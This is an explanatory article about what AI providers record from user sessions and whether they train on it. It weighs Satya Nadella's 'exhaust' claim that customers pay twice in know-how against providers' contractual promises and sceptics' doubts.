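# Do AI providers learn from their users? Usage data, model training and the "exhaust" claim

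## What an AI service records, and the ways it can be used

People mostly use large AI models as a hosted service. The model runs on computers controlled by a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and users reach it through a chat window, a programming tool or another company's software. Whatever they type goes to the provider, along with any documents or code the model needs to answer. The provider accumulates interaction data, which consists of users' prompts, the model's outputs, users' corrections and ratings, the suggestions they accepted or rejected, and tool calls, which are the commands run by an AI agent (a model that works through a task in several steps).

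This record became the subject of a public dispute in 2026. In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that models learn from "exhaust", meaning people's prompts, the tools that agents use and especially the corrections people make, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*. The term implies that interaction data is a by-product of a company's work. Nadella complained that AI laboratories use it to build better models at the customer's expense. Providers reply that by default they do not train on business customers' content, and sceptics doubt that the data is worth much. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what a provider holds after an ordinary session and what it can do with it.

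### One session and its traces

Suppose a developer maintains the software for an online shop in New York. Invoices for orders placed late in the evening show the next day's date, and she asks a hosted coding assistant to fix this. The assistant opens several files, finds that the database stores order times in UTC (the world's reference time, some hours ahead of New York) and proposes storing local time instead. She rejects the edit and explains that the warehouse system also uses that column and needs UTC, so the conversion should happen only where the shop prints the invoice. The assistant writes a second edit along those lines and runs the shop's tests, and she keeps the edit.

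Afterwards the provider's servers may hold all of the following.

| Kind of record | In this session |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The bug report; the explanation about the warehouse |
| Context | The files that the assistant opened, their names, the code around her cursor |
| Outputs | Both proposed edits, with any commentary |
| Tool calls | File searches and test runs, with their results |
| Reactions | The rejected edit, the kept edit, a thumbs up or down if she gave one |
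| Operational data | Account, time, model version, delays, errors |

GitHub's published list of interaction data for Copilot, its coding assistant, includes most of these items. GitHub also hosts the code of millions of projects. It does not train on private code "at rest", meaning the stored copy. But snippets of that code count as interaction data when they pass through a live Copilot session, as the company explained in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

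Data takes different routes in different products. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, runs on the developer's own machine and sends prompts and outputs over the network. It also sends operational measurements, which exclude code and file paths, according to Anthropic's *Data usage* page. Code can still reach Anthropic inside the prompts. When the tool and the model come from different companies, both may handle the session data. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, passes requests through its own servers even when the developer pays another company for the model, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

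### Answering does not change the model

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what answer it gives to a text. Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor used as the starting point for Composer 2, has 1.04 trillion weights, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Training uses data to change the weights. Inference is running the finished model. The provider's computers load the weights and calculate an answer from the text they have received, without changing the weights. The developer's whole session is inference. Thousands of other people may use the same weights in the same minute, and what she sends about her warehouse has no effect on the answers they get.

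The second edit took account of the developer's objection to the first because the model received her words again, though to her it looks as if the model had learned. Anthropic's interface for programmers is stateless by default, so the calling software has to send the full conversation with every request, according to *Using the Messages API*. When the developer rejected the first edit, the assistant sent the model her original request, the files, the failed edit and her objection as one long text. Programmers can even write the model's earlier replies themselves, and the model will continue from answers it never gave. Anthropic is also testing an option that holds the conversation on its servers between turns, for five minutes after the latest request, but the servers still hold it as text.

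Memory features, which carry information from one chat to the next, work on the same principle. ChatGPT has had one since 2024. At first it kept short notes, such as a trip the user had asked it to remember. OpenAI later added a background process that goes through past chats and writes up what seems relevant, and *Dreaming* described a stronger version in June 2026. The process can update entries as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a note about a past trip. The software then supplies the relevant notes as context for a new chat. A user can open the summary and correct or delete individual items, which is not possible with a model's weights.

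So if the developer starts a fresh session next week, with no memory feature and no mention of the warehouse, the assistant may well propose the same bad edit. The notes a memory feature keeps to personalise one person's answers can also become training material. According to *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when a separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on.

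### Where a reaction could enter training

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of training text for Claude Opus 5. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and fluent prose but leaves it unreliable at carrying out requests.

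Post-training then teaches the pretrained model to do useful work, often through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a test or a judge gives the attempt a score, called the reward signal, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. For Composer 2, Cursor first continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5 on text that was mostly code. It then gave the model coding tasks in simulated copies of Cursor's own editor, ran several attempts at each, and updated the weights according to how good the solutions were.

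As training text, the developer's session would be a tiny fraction of trillions of tokens. It could be more useful in post-training, where her reactions could be used to score the model's edits. Code is usually scored with automatic tests, but the shop's tests might have passed the first edit because they need not cover the warehouse's separate software. Only the developer knew the edit was wrong. If she had clicked a thumbs down, she would have given explicit feedback, a rating that the user chooses to give. Rejecting one edit and keeping the other is implicit feedback, which the provider infers from behaviour. Her sentence about the warehouse is more informative than either because it gives the reason.

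In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a research team used records of senior engineers at its own company working with a coding assistant. A second language model labelled each engineer's reply as a positive or negative verdict on the assistant's previous turn, and gave a reason for the negative ones. Rephrasing the same request counted as an implicit rejection. The model also recorded whether the verdict was fair, because people sometimes reject work that is exactly what they asked for. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes signals from real use as "noisy, delayed, and sparse" compared with the clean pass or fail of a software test. A developer might also keep an edit because she is in a hurry, not because it is good.

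Using an AI product changes the model only if staff at the provider choose the data, build the scoring and run the training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports, for example, that Cursor's researchers treat users' reactions to Composer as rewards and release a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, as often as every five hours.

### Other uses of the same session

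A provider can do four things with the developer's session: train a model on it, build evaluations from it, base product decisions on it, and monitor it for misuse.

An evaluation is a test that a company runs on a model, often before release. To make one from this session, the provider would save the shop's code as it stood, give a later model the same bug report, and check whether that model leaves the database column alone. The test doesn't change the model's weights, but its scores help the provider decide how to change them and which version to release. Cursor built its in-house test, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. Real requests, like the developer's, are short and leave much unstated. The median request in CursorBench is 390 characters, a third or less of the length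 in public benchmarks.

OpenAI also replays past ChatGPT conversations through a candidate model to estimate how often that model would misbehave once released. It has analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way, after removing account identifiers, and took them only from users who allow their data to improve models. OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that the method forecast real rates of misbehaviour substantially better than the alternatives tested, for the kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half.

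A provider can use these records to make product decisions without training a model on them. Claude Code sometimes asks users to rate a session and then, separately, whether Anthropic may look at the transcript to improve the product. A user who agrees uploads the conversation, including the code. Anthropic may keep it for up to six months and says it won't train its models on it, but its staff can still use it to find where the tool fails. Cursor also runs A/B tests, which give different versions of its assistant to randomly chosen groups of users. Its measures include how often an agent's edit stays in the code and how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up. The developer's objection would probably count as such a follow-up. If many sessions went wrong over dates and time zones, a product team would have a reason to build something to handle them.

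Safety monitoring means scanning use for signs of abuse, such as attempts to plan a cyberattack. Some abuse shows up only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including for customers who had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the need to detect such abuse as the reason. By November, Anthropic had offered eligible customers a temporary exemption, but its automated safety checks still run on all their traffic (*Covered Models*).

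A promise about one of these uses therefore leaves the others open. A provider that promises the developer not to train on her session could keep that promise and still turn the session into a test, count it in a product survey and scan it for abuse. A user's choice about training may not cover every kind of training either. On personal accounts, Anthropic may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team. *Is my data used for model training?* lists this as a separate ground from the user's choice about improving Claude.

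### Keeping data and training on it

Retention, meaning how long a provider keeps a copy of the data, is separate from whether the data is used for training. OpenAI's developer documentation lists the two in separate columns. The "Data used for training" column says "No" for every service, but retention varies. Many services keep logs for 30 days to detect abuse, and stored conversations remain until the customer deletes them. A provider can therefore store data for years without using it to train a model.

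A provider could also train on user data and then delete it. A rule requiring deletion after 30 days would not by itself prevent this, since Cursor, for example, can go from user reactions to a new checkpoint in about five hours. Deleting the text would not undo the change to the model's weights.

Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no copy of prompts and outputs after answering, which rules out most later uses of the text. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI still promises separately not to train on customer content. It also classes usage statistics and billing records as system data rather than customer content, so a provider can know how much the developer's company uses a model without keeping any of her text.

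The promises a provider makes to a user depend first on the type of account. An individual account is a free or paid personal plan, and a business account is a company plan or API access under commercial terms. Providers usually have different rules for training on data from the two.

### Four questions inside the exhaust claim

Nadella's sentence about exhaust combines several claims that can be true or false independently. For the developer and her invoices, the separate claims are as follows.

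1. **Is the data allowed into training?** This depends on her account, her settings and the contract that her employer signed.
2. **Does it teach the model anything?** A rejected edit and a sentence about a warehouse may hold a lesson that carries over to other people's code, or only a fact about one shop.
3. **Does it give the provider a lasting lead?** A model could improve from sessions like hers while competitors reach the same level by other means, for instance with synthetic tasks, practice problems that they build for training.
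4. **What does the provider learn without any training?** Tests, usage counts and complaints can tell a company what to build next, and perhaps which of its customers' markets to enter, while the weights stay exactly as they were.

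## The case that customers pay twice

Nadella made this complaint most fully in "The Reverse Information Paradox", an essay he posted on X on 12 July 2026 and on his blog, sn scratchpad. He starts from a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in a 1962 paper on why private firms invest too little in invention.

### Arrow's paradox, turned round

Suppose an engineer has found a way to run a dye works on a third less steam and wants to sell the method to a factory. The owner can't tell what the method is worth until the engineer explains it, and then he no longer needs to buy it. As Arrow put it, "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has it for nothing. A machine doesn't raise this problem, because the owner can try it out and return it.

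Patents partly solve the problem. With a patent, the engineer can publish the method and still sue anyone who uses it without a licence, so she can show it before she sells it. But patent law protects only inventions that someone can describe precisely and claim as new, which excludes a credit manager's sense of which customers will pay late.

In Nadella's version, the buyer makes the risky disclosure. An AI company can sell answers without revealing how its model works, but the customer has to explain its own business to get a good answer. The buyer, Nadella writes, "risks giving away knowledge, just in order to use what they bought". Customers therefore pay twice, first in money and then in know-how. He expects the imbalance to grow, because the seller learns more about the customer with every use, while the customer finds out very little about what the seller is learning. Patents don't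 solve this reverse paradox, and he says it needs its own equivalent.

Arrow's factory owner knows the method as soon as he hears it, but a model does not learn a fact when a user types it in, because answering does not change its weights. The provider learns what the customer disclosed only if its staff keep the information, or process it as it passes through, and then use it.

### From one correction to a product for everyone

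The argument begins with the claim that customers must supply private context to get useful answers from a model, and more of it to get better ones. Suppose an insurer's staff use a hosted model to draft decisions on storm-damage claims. The drafts will be generic until the insurer supplies its policy wording, its past decisions and its rules for sending out an inspector.

Users also correct the AI's drafts. For example, an experienced claims handler might reject a draft approval and write that hail that dents the gutters on only one side of a house rarely ruins the whole roof. She learned that over twenty years, and the insurer may never have written it down. Her correction now records it alongside the case it applies to and the draft it overrules. Nadella regards corrections like this as the most valuable part of the "exhaust". He writes that "every correction is distilled into institutional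 know-how" and that the knowledge leaks "trace by trace, correction by correction, eval by eval". A trace is the record of what an agent did, and an "eval" is an evaluation.

The insurer sees only its own corrections. A provider that serves forty insurers could see the corrections of all forty, notice which ones recur, and train a model or write instructions to apply them. It could then sell the improved service to every insurer, including those that never employed anyone who knew about one-sided hail. It could also offer to handle claims itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Nadella thinks companies are giving the laboratories the means to compete with them one day.

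The insurer in this story loses exclusivity. Its handler still knows everything she knew before, and the insurer also gets a model that other firms' handlers have improved. The second payment therefore falls most heavily on the companies with the best judgement. A mediocre insurer might gain overall, because it contributes little and benefits from its rivals' pooled skill. Nadella had worried about the overall balance between providers and customers since at least November 2025, when he cited a remark by Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that a true platform creates more value for its users than for its owner. The exhaust claim implies that AI services may not meet that standard.

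Nadella calls a company's know-how its "particular intelligence, in Hayek's sense", but the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning weakens Nadella's claim. Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, and that no central office could gather it and use it in time because it is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing. If that still holds, an AI provider would gain little from forty insurers' corrections. Nadella's claim requires providers to do what Hayek thought planners could not. This is more plausible now than in Hayek's day, since large models can process millions of conversations that no office could read. But Nadella gives no measurement of how much value moves this way and cites no research that has tried to find out, as PPC Land (2026) pointed out.

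### Who may learn from whom

Nadella also objects to the laboratories' terms. When they train on public text, they rely on fair use, a doctrine in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He accepts that they need this right, but finds it "ironic" that they then restrict distillation, which is training one model on another model's outputs, and reserve the right to learn from their customers' use.

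The insurer could save ten thousand of the hosted model's drafts, with its handlers' corrections, and use them to train its own small model to write claims decisions. If the provider's terms forbid this, the insurer cannot transfer the hosted model's skill to a model it owns, while the provider may still learn from the insurer's skill. Nadella argues that when learning flows in only one direction, the economic value goes to whoever owns the learning infrastructure, and the people who created the knowledge lose out.

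The providers can answer that a laboratory spends enormous sums on a model, and a rival that collects enough of its answers could copy much of its behaviour for little more than the price of the queries. Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing for federal action against this kind of copying, known as distillation, that same month. The providers can add that customers agreed to the restriction when they signed up. Critics can reply that the people whose web pages went into training never agreed to anything.

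The strength of Nadella's complaint depends on whether a provider learns from the customers it restricts, and on how far the restriction reaches. The main providers promise not to train on business customers' content. A provider that keeps this promise takes much less from the insurer than Nadella's sentence suggests, though it still trained on the public's text. As for the restriction, Nadella asks that companies be free to use outputs from their own tasks and queries, which is much narrower than harvesting answers on every subject to clone a general model. A ban that doesn't distinguish between the two also stops the insurer from using outputs from its own tasks.

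### A boundary around what a company learns

Ordinary data protection would not address the complaint, because an insurer can keep its customer database secure and still give away its claims expertise in prompts and corrections. Nadella proposes a "trust boundary" around everything an organisation learns from: its data, traces, evaluations, memory and the weights of any model it has trained further on its own material. Nothing, "not even the intelligence exhaust", would cross the boundary without consent.

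The insurer might collect several hundred old claims whose right outcome it knows and use them as a private test. It would store every correction on its own systems and train a model on realistic practice claims inside its own closed-off part of a cloud service. A layer of software between its staff and the models would decide which model gets each claim and what background information goes with it. If a provider raised its prices or changed its terms, the insurer would switch to another model and rerun the private test to see what it had lost. Whenever it changed an instruction or retrained its model, it would keep the change only if the test score rose. Nadella calls this last part a "hill climbing machine", and he groups the whole programme under control, capability, choice, cost and compounding.

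The boundary protects what a company accumulates better than it protects what the company has to disclose. If the insurer sends its hardest claims to a hosted model, those prompts leave the boundary, and it must again rely on the provider's promise. To avoid that, it would have to run a model itself, perhaps an open-weight one, which anyone can download, and accept any loss of quality. Small firms would struggle to do any of this because they rarely employ people who can build training environments. Nadella names no Microsoft product or contract clause that would provide the boundary. Microsoft sells cloud services on which customers could build one, and it helped create the arrangement he warns about, as The Next Web noted in *Nadella says you pay for AI twice*.

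He had given a broader reason for the programme a month earlier, in an essay called "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". A company will need both human capital, meaning the skills of its staff, and "token capital", meaning AI capabilities that it owns and controls, he argues, according to The Decoder. He thinks choosing the best model matters less than building a learning loop on top of whichever models a company uses. A firm can hand over a task or even a whole job, he writes, but "you can never offload your learning". He fears that models will "continuously absorb the expertise of humans and organizations and commoditize it".

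This argument holds even if the provider never looks at the insurer's sessions. If the insurer keeps no record of its handlers' corrections and has no test of good work, it still ends up with a subscription and no way to get better at claims faster than other subscribers. A company could therefore accept all of the June essay and doubt the July one.

In July, Nadella also cited Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software that companies and governments use to combine their data and run AI on it. According to Karp, technically able customers want "control over their compute, their models, their data stack, and their alpha". Alpha is an investor's word for returns above the market's, and Karp uses it for whatever gives a firm its edge. He says these customers want to know that they own the means of production and are not transferring it to someone else. Karp is describing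 what buyers fear, but Nadella goes further and says that "the current regime does precisely the transfer Karp and companies fear". Buyers could fear this transfer even if it isn't happening, and Nadella's evidence that it is happening is the argument from corrections.

### Replacement through knowledge acquisition

Two Stanford law students, Dinneen and Vagle (2026), give the most detailed account of how the transfer could happen. In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, they describe a laboratory that extracts information from a business customer's use of AI and builds products that compete with that customer. They think software, law and finance are the most exposed, because staff there type the substance of the business into the model. A provider that linked many employees' sessions might learn more about a firm than any one employee knows. Note-taking devices and industrial robots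 could later extend the risk to manufacturing and other trades that now reveal little in text.

They sort the possible methods in two ways. A provider can learn overtly, with the customer's knowledge, or covertly. It can do so either through separate training runs, which produce a new version of the model from stored data, or through continual learning, which updates the model directly as people use it. The combinations look roughly like this.

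| | Separate training runs | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Covert** | The provider keeps customers' data in breach of the contract, or through a gap in it, and trains the next version on it | The weights absorb lessons from sessions as they happen, and the provider need not store the text |
| **Overt** | The provider makes permission to store and train on data a condition of using its best model | The customer knowingly accepts a model that changes with its use |

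Overt sharing need not involve pressure. A customer might agree in return for payment, or for a specialised model trained on its own industry's data.

The second distinction matters because many safeguards work by limiting storage. Training in separate runs requires a provider to hold large amounts of customer data for weeks or months, so a deletion rule can restrict the practice. Continual learning would remove the need to store that data and make the practice harder to detect. Providers still release most large general models in fixed versions, but Cursor's frequent retraining on users' reactions already falls somewhere between separate runs and continual learning.

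Dinneen and Vagle expect providers' promises to weaken as the providers gain market power. In their account, information from business customers improves a leading model and widens its lead over open-weight alternatives, so customers depend on it more and can bargain less. The provider can then ask for looser terms, which bring in more information. High stock-market valuations add to the pressure, because investors who expect very fast growth will want providers to move into their customers' markets. Providers can usually change their terms unilaterally, and each new model gives them an occasion to do so.

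Their main example is Anthropic's refusal to offer Claude Fable 5 to organisations with zero data retention. It shows that a provider with a model people badly want can change the rules on storage. It is weaker evidence about training, since Anthropic says it does not train on the data it keeps under this rule. In a smaller case from the same summer, customers had more influence. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, published new terms on 1 July 2026 that left customers unsure how its AI training setting interacted with a feature that pools data from many accounts. Customers objected, and HubSpot withdrew the terms within four days, PPC Land reported. Customers who can easily move elsewhere have this influence, but it is unclear whether buyers of the best models will keep it.

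Dinneen and Vagle list several things that could stop the loop. Competition among several leading providers, or from open-weight models nearly as good as the best, would keep any one provider from dictating terms. Customers could use private clouds or "unlinkable inference", a developing technique meant to stop a provider linking requests to one another or to the customer who sent them. The knowledge needed to compete in a market may also be tacit, so nobody could piece it together from prompts, which is Hayek's objection again. A provider caught using prompts this way would also badly damage its reputation.

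They also say that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether any of them does this now, or to what extent. They argue from incentives and opportunity. They observe that startups are already losing business to new features in products such as ChatGPT, but OpenAI could have thought of those features by reading the startups' websites. The nearest precedent they offer comes from online retail and didn't require model training. European regulators accused Amazon of using non-public data about independent sellers on its site to guide its own retail decisions, and Amazon promised to stop.

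### What the claim predicts

Direct proof will be hard to get. Only the laboratories know exactly what went into a training run, and Nadella himself writes in a later post, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to specific training data. So the claim has to be tested by its consequences, of which there are several.

If market power weakens promises, the provider with the clearest lead should be the first to loosen its terms on business data, or to make training rights a condition of access. It would count against the claim if a provider kept its promises through a long lead, or if trailing providers weakened theirs first.

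If corrections carry transferable know-how, a model trained on some companies' corrections should do better on the work of other companies that contributed none. It should also outperform a model that the provider trained by spending the same money in other ways, such as on synthetic tasks. An improvement that appeared only in the contributing company's own work would be personalisation, which might be useful to that company but wouldn't help its rivals.

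If usage data gives a lasting lead, providers with far more users should pull ahead in the kinds of work their users do, and stay ahead of providers with similar computing power but few users. If newcomers and open-weight models keep catching up within months, the data may be valuable without giving anyone a durable advantage.

If the fear of replacement is justified, providers should launch products in the markets where customers have used their models most, and those products should reflect details that outsiders could not have learned from public sources. Entering such a market is weak evidence on its own, because large, profitable markets attract both customers and competitors. Stronger evidence would be a provider copying something it could have learned only from its logs.

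## The case that the claim is overstated

Providers reply to Nadella that they have signed contracts promising not to do what he describes. Sceptics doubt that a provider would gain much from customers' sessions even if it trained on all of them.

### What the providers have promised

In its enterprise agreement, OpenAI promises that it "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. Anthropic's commercial terms include the sentence "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services", and Google makes a similar commitment to its business customers. Dinneen and Vagle complain that OpenAI and Anthropic don't explain what "improving" or "training" covers, but even they think the two companies' wording probably rules out training by current or newer methods.

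If the claims handler who rejects a draft and explains about one-sided hail is using her employer's business account, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic may train on her note by default. Nadella's claim that every correction becomes know-how would then hold for her only if the provider broke the contract, found a way around its wording or got the insurer's consent.

Karp attacked the laboratories on CNBC at the start of July 2026. On 9 July, Battelle (2026) wrote in *Who Stole My Alpha?* that he had not yet seen a formal response from them but was sure one was coming. On 19 August, OpenAI addressed the worry in a post that did not name Karp or Nadella. It repeated that it does not train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in, and that its staff cannot review the content of customers with zero data retention. OpenAI also took a dig at Anthropic, complaining of "recent frontier-model deployments"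 that had required customers to let a provider keep sensitive material.

OpenAI also previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to catch abuse that shows up only across many requests, without OpenAI keeping the requests. The customer keeps them on infrastructure it controls, where automated checks run over related sessions. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal. A day later, news came out that Anthropic was planning a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers who insist on zero retention would hold the data themselves or with certain cloud companies. Either arrangement would also make the text unavailable for later training.

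Anthropic was more open to criticism because its 30-day retention rule at first allowed no opt-out and also covered customers who reached the models through other companies' platforms, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Many companies still had an "almost allergic reaction", a consultant told Forlini (2026) in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*. They were angry about storage, and Anthropic had not withdrawn its promise about training. Both companies also collect metadata, or records of use. OpenAI says this serves only "to better understand how our services are used". Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises this data and doesn't train models on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*.

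The providers' case is different for individuals, because providers do train on many personal accounts. They argue that users can switch training off and that the benefit is shared, as the name of OpenAI's setting, "Improve the model for everyone", suggests. If thousands of people mark down answers that confuse time zones, the next model may stop making that mistake for everyone, including users who contributed nothing. Real conversations also help with safety, as when OpenAI replayed past chats through unreleased models. Most individuals also lose little by contributing, because few of them, unlike an insurer, make money from knowing something that others don't.

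### How much there is to learn

A correction teaches a model something of general use only if the model makes a mistake, the user notices it and reacts in a way the provider can read, and the reason for her reaction holds outside her own firm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the insurer's handlers process 1,000 drafts. The model gets 100 wrong, the handlers catch 60 of those, and they explain 15 of their rejections. If ten of the explanations concern the insurer's own policy wording, only five teach anything about claims in general. Most of the other sessions confirm what the model could already do. Wang and colleagues described a similar difficulty when they called signals from real use sparse and noisy.

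Scale weakens this argument. Five lessons in a thousand sessions become 5,000 in a million, and a second model can pick them out, as one did with the engineers' replies in *The Verification Horizon*. So the sceptic must also show that the lessons repeat. If the 5,000 reduce to forty distinct points about hail, gutters and roofs, the provider could have learned them from a retired adjuster in an afternoon.

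Figures about leaks don't show how much AI providers can learn from their users, because sensitive data need not be instructive. Singh, in *Nadella's Half-Drawn Ledger*, cites the security firm Cyberhaven, which classed 34.8% of the data that workers submitted to AI tools as sensitive. But a policyholder's bank details are highly sensitive and would teach a model nothing useful, while the remark about hail would pass most confidentiality filters.

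Sceptics also point to other sources of recent progress. The laboratories all pretrained on much the same internet data, so they now compete largely through post-training. They use enormous amounts of computing power to train on tasks and marking schemes that specialists write, and on synthetic tasks of the kind Cursor uses. Firms such as Surge and Mercor sell the expert material. If customers' corrections were as good, a laboratory would have less reason to pay specialists to write cases from scratch. Nadella himself said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* that some of the performance of Microsoft's own models came from another source. Microsoft distilled from OpenAI's models, whose technology it has the right to use, and then applied reinforcement learning.

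However, the payments to specialists can support the opposite conclusion. Laboratories may buy expert work because their contracts keep them from using the corrections that business customers produce for free. Their purchases include worked cases, standards for marking them and records of experts' decisions, which is close to what Nadella says leaks out of companies. The market is therefore evidence that such material is valuable, but also that a laboratory can get it without using customers' logs. If an insurer's retired staff sell its know-how, the insurer can't keep it exclusive by guarding its prompts.

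Finally, much of what a firm knows may never reach the model because it consists of tacit skills, which people can't easily put into words. Dinneen and Vagle concede this despite their alarm. The claims handler may sense from a phone call that a roofer is padding his invoice, but she would never type that into a chat window. An insurer also depends on licences, capital and the trust of its brokers, which the model can't get from transcripts.

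This argument works better for prompts than for corrections. People often reveal through their choices what they can't state as a rule, and a log of accepted and rejected drafts records such choices. The hedge fund Bridgewater, for instance, could not put all its investors' judgement into written instructions, but it taught a model more of that judgement with examples the investors had labelled. Firms also now give agents access to their email, files and internal systems, so more of the work leaves a record, though what happens away from the computer does not. In any case, Dinneen and Vagle suspect that the value of business data lies mostly in "an aggregated set of non-secret, generalized knowledge", which a provider could assemble without learning any single secret.

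### Who gains if customers believe it

Nolan points out that Microsoft sells both the private cloud environments and the model-switching software that Nadella recommends. Landymore (2026) observes in *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out* that Microsoft would also profit if more firms ran open-weight models on its servers. The timing also fits a commercial motive, since Singh notes that in April 2026 OpenAI won the right to offer its models through any cloud company, which ended an exclusive arrangement with Microsoft. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft had built its own models partly to license them to enterprises, which would then keep improving them.

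Microsoft has more at stake than selling its own products, since it has invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic and would lose money if customers left them. It also collects the same sort of data through its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which logs prompts and responses. Microsoft promises not to train its foundation models on them. A customer who follows Nadella's advice may therefore be relying on much the same kind of promise from a different company.

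Karp has a more obvious interest. Palantir's software lets clients use any model, and the company says it does so without exposing what gives them their edge. Karp told CNBC that business customers were privately "livid" with their AI suppliers, and Palantir then published a nine-point manifesto on "AI sovereignty", meaning a company's control over its own AI. Battelle thinks Karp was "obviously talking his own book" and that he and Nadella are exploiting companies' fear to win business. Battelle also thinks the point is sound but old. Platforms have absorbed the advantages of other industries, from media to retail, for 25 years, and he thinks what is new is that the injured parties are now corporations with the power to object.

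Others who repeat the warning also have something to sell. In *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore*, Chavez (2026), a partner in an investment firm, compares companies' present confidence with that of the media companies that handed over their advertising space two decades ago. Fish (2026), who wrote *Alex Karp was right*, runs a company whose software works without the cloud.

Makers of coding tools have a reason to talk up usage data. Cursor wants developers to know that its assistant keeps improving from their reactions, because that is a reason to choose it. If it overstates how much it learns, it makes the exhaust claim look stronger than it is. A coding company's advertising is therefore not independent confirmation of Nadella's warning.

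The laboratories need business customers to trust them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have filed confidentially to go public. Forlini describes OpenAI's August statement as a bid for customers annoyed by Anthropic's retention rule. The laboratories' bans on distillation, which The Decoder also reported, show that they think a record of exchanges with a model can be very valuable. The bans don't prove that customers' corrections are very valuable too, because a weak model can learn far more from a strong model's answers than a strong model can from an ordinary user's replies.

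### A different rule for consumers

Nadella limited his own warning in an interview on CNN on 26 July. The host, Fareed Zakaria, suggested that AI companies take people's ideas and ways of thinking and use them to improve their models. He asked whether companies and consumers should have control over this, and Nadella replied "A hundred percent", according to Windows Latest. But Nadella added that there has "got to be some value exchange in the consumer space", where people get something free, "maybe for your data", much as they do with advertising. He said a firm was different because it creates knowledge and needs to keep it inside.

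Landymore called this hypocritical. The distinction has some merit, since a person who asks for a recipe has no competitors and somebody has to pay for a free service. But an exchange could suit businesses too. An insurer might share its corrections in return for a lower price, if it knew what they were worth. And some people on personal plans, such as freelance adjusters and employees who use their own accounts at work, type in the same kind of know-how as the insurer's staff. A survey that Singh cites found that 77% of employees who use AI had pasted company data into a chatbot. Microsoft's own practice varies. Its Copilot app doesn't train on conversations unless the user opts in, while GitHub, which Microsoft owns, changed its terms in 2026 so that individual users must opt out of training.

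### How much a speaker's interest matters

Nadella's warning that AI providers take valuable know-how from business customers is weak evidence that they do, because it helps him sell cloud services and he would probably give it whether or not it was true. Suppose a listener starts from even odds that the practice is real, and the head of a cloud company would issue such a warning with probability 0.9 if it were and 0.8 if it were not. Hearing the warning moves the odds from 1:1 to 0.9:0.8, a probability of about 53%. Suppose instead that a laboratory engineer resigns and reports the practice, and that the chance of this is 0.03 if the practice is real and 0.001 if it is not. The same even odds would then become 30:1, or about 97%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a listener should want more evidence than Nadella's word.

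Whether corrections carry transferable know-how doesn't depend on who points it out. Singh suggests asking which parts of Nadella's argument would hold if someone else made it. If a trade union had published his essay, it would still be true that good answers require private context and that corrections record expertise. The claim that the transfer is already under way would still need evidence, and the advice to build everything inside a cloud account would look like one option among several.

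A provider's public denial is weak evidence, because a laboratory that secretly trained on customers' content would deny it too. A contract is stronger evidence, because a company that breaks one risks lawsuits, lost customers and leaks by employees. Zero retention is stronger still, though customers have to take the provider's word that it is in force. A promise can also change. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that customers had sent through its API, and did not exclude such data from training by default until March 2023.

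Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements. Singh reports that on 10 June, a day after Anthropic's retention rule took effect, Microsoft stopped its own staff from using Claude Fable 5, though its customers could still get the model through Microsoft's services. Nvidia, which sells chips to the laboratories, has also reportedly restricted employees' use of advanced models. Both companies gave up some capability, so their concern about confidentiality is probably sincere. But neither decision is evidence that a provider has trained on a customer's data.

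The sceptics' arguments are about what a model can learn from text, and they hardly apply to what a provider's staff can learn from watching how people use a product.

| Question | The exhaust claim | The providers | The sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the data allowed into training? | Customers have too little control to prevent it | Not business content, by default; individuals can opt out | Permission matters less than people think |
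| Does it teach the model anything? | Yes, above all the corrections | Yes, where users allow it, and everyone benefits | Little, because lessons are rare, repetitive or local |
| Does it give a lasting lead? | Yes, to whoever owns the learning infrastructure | Not part of their reply | No; computing power, expert tasks and synthetic tasks matter more |
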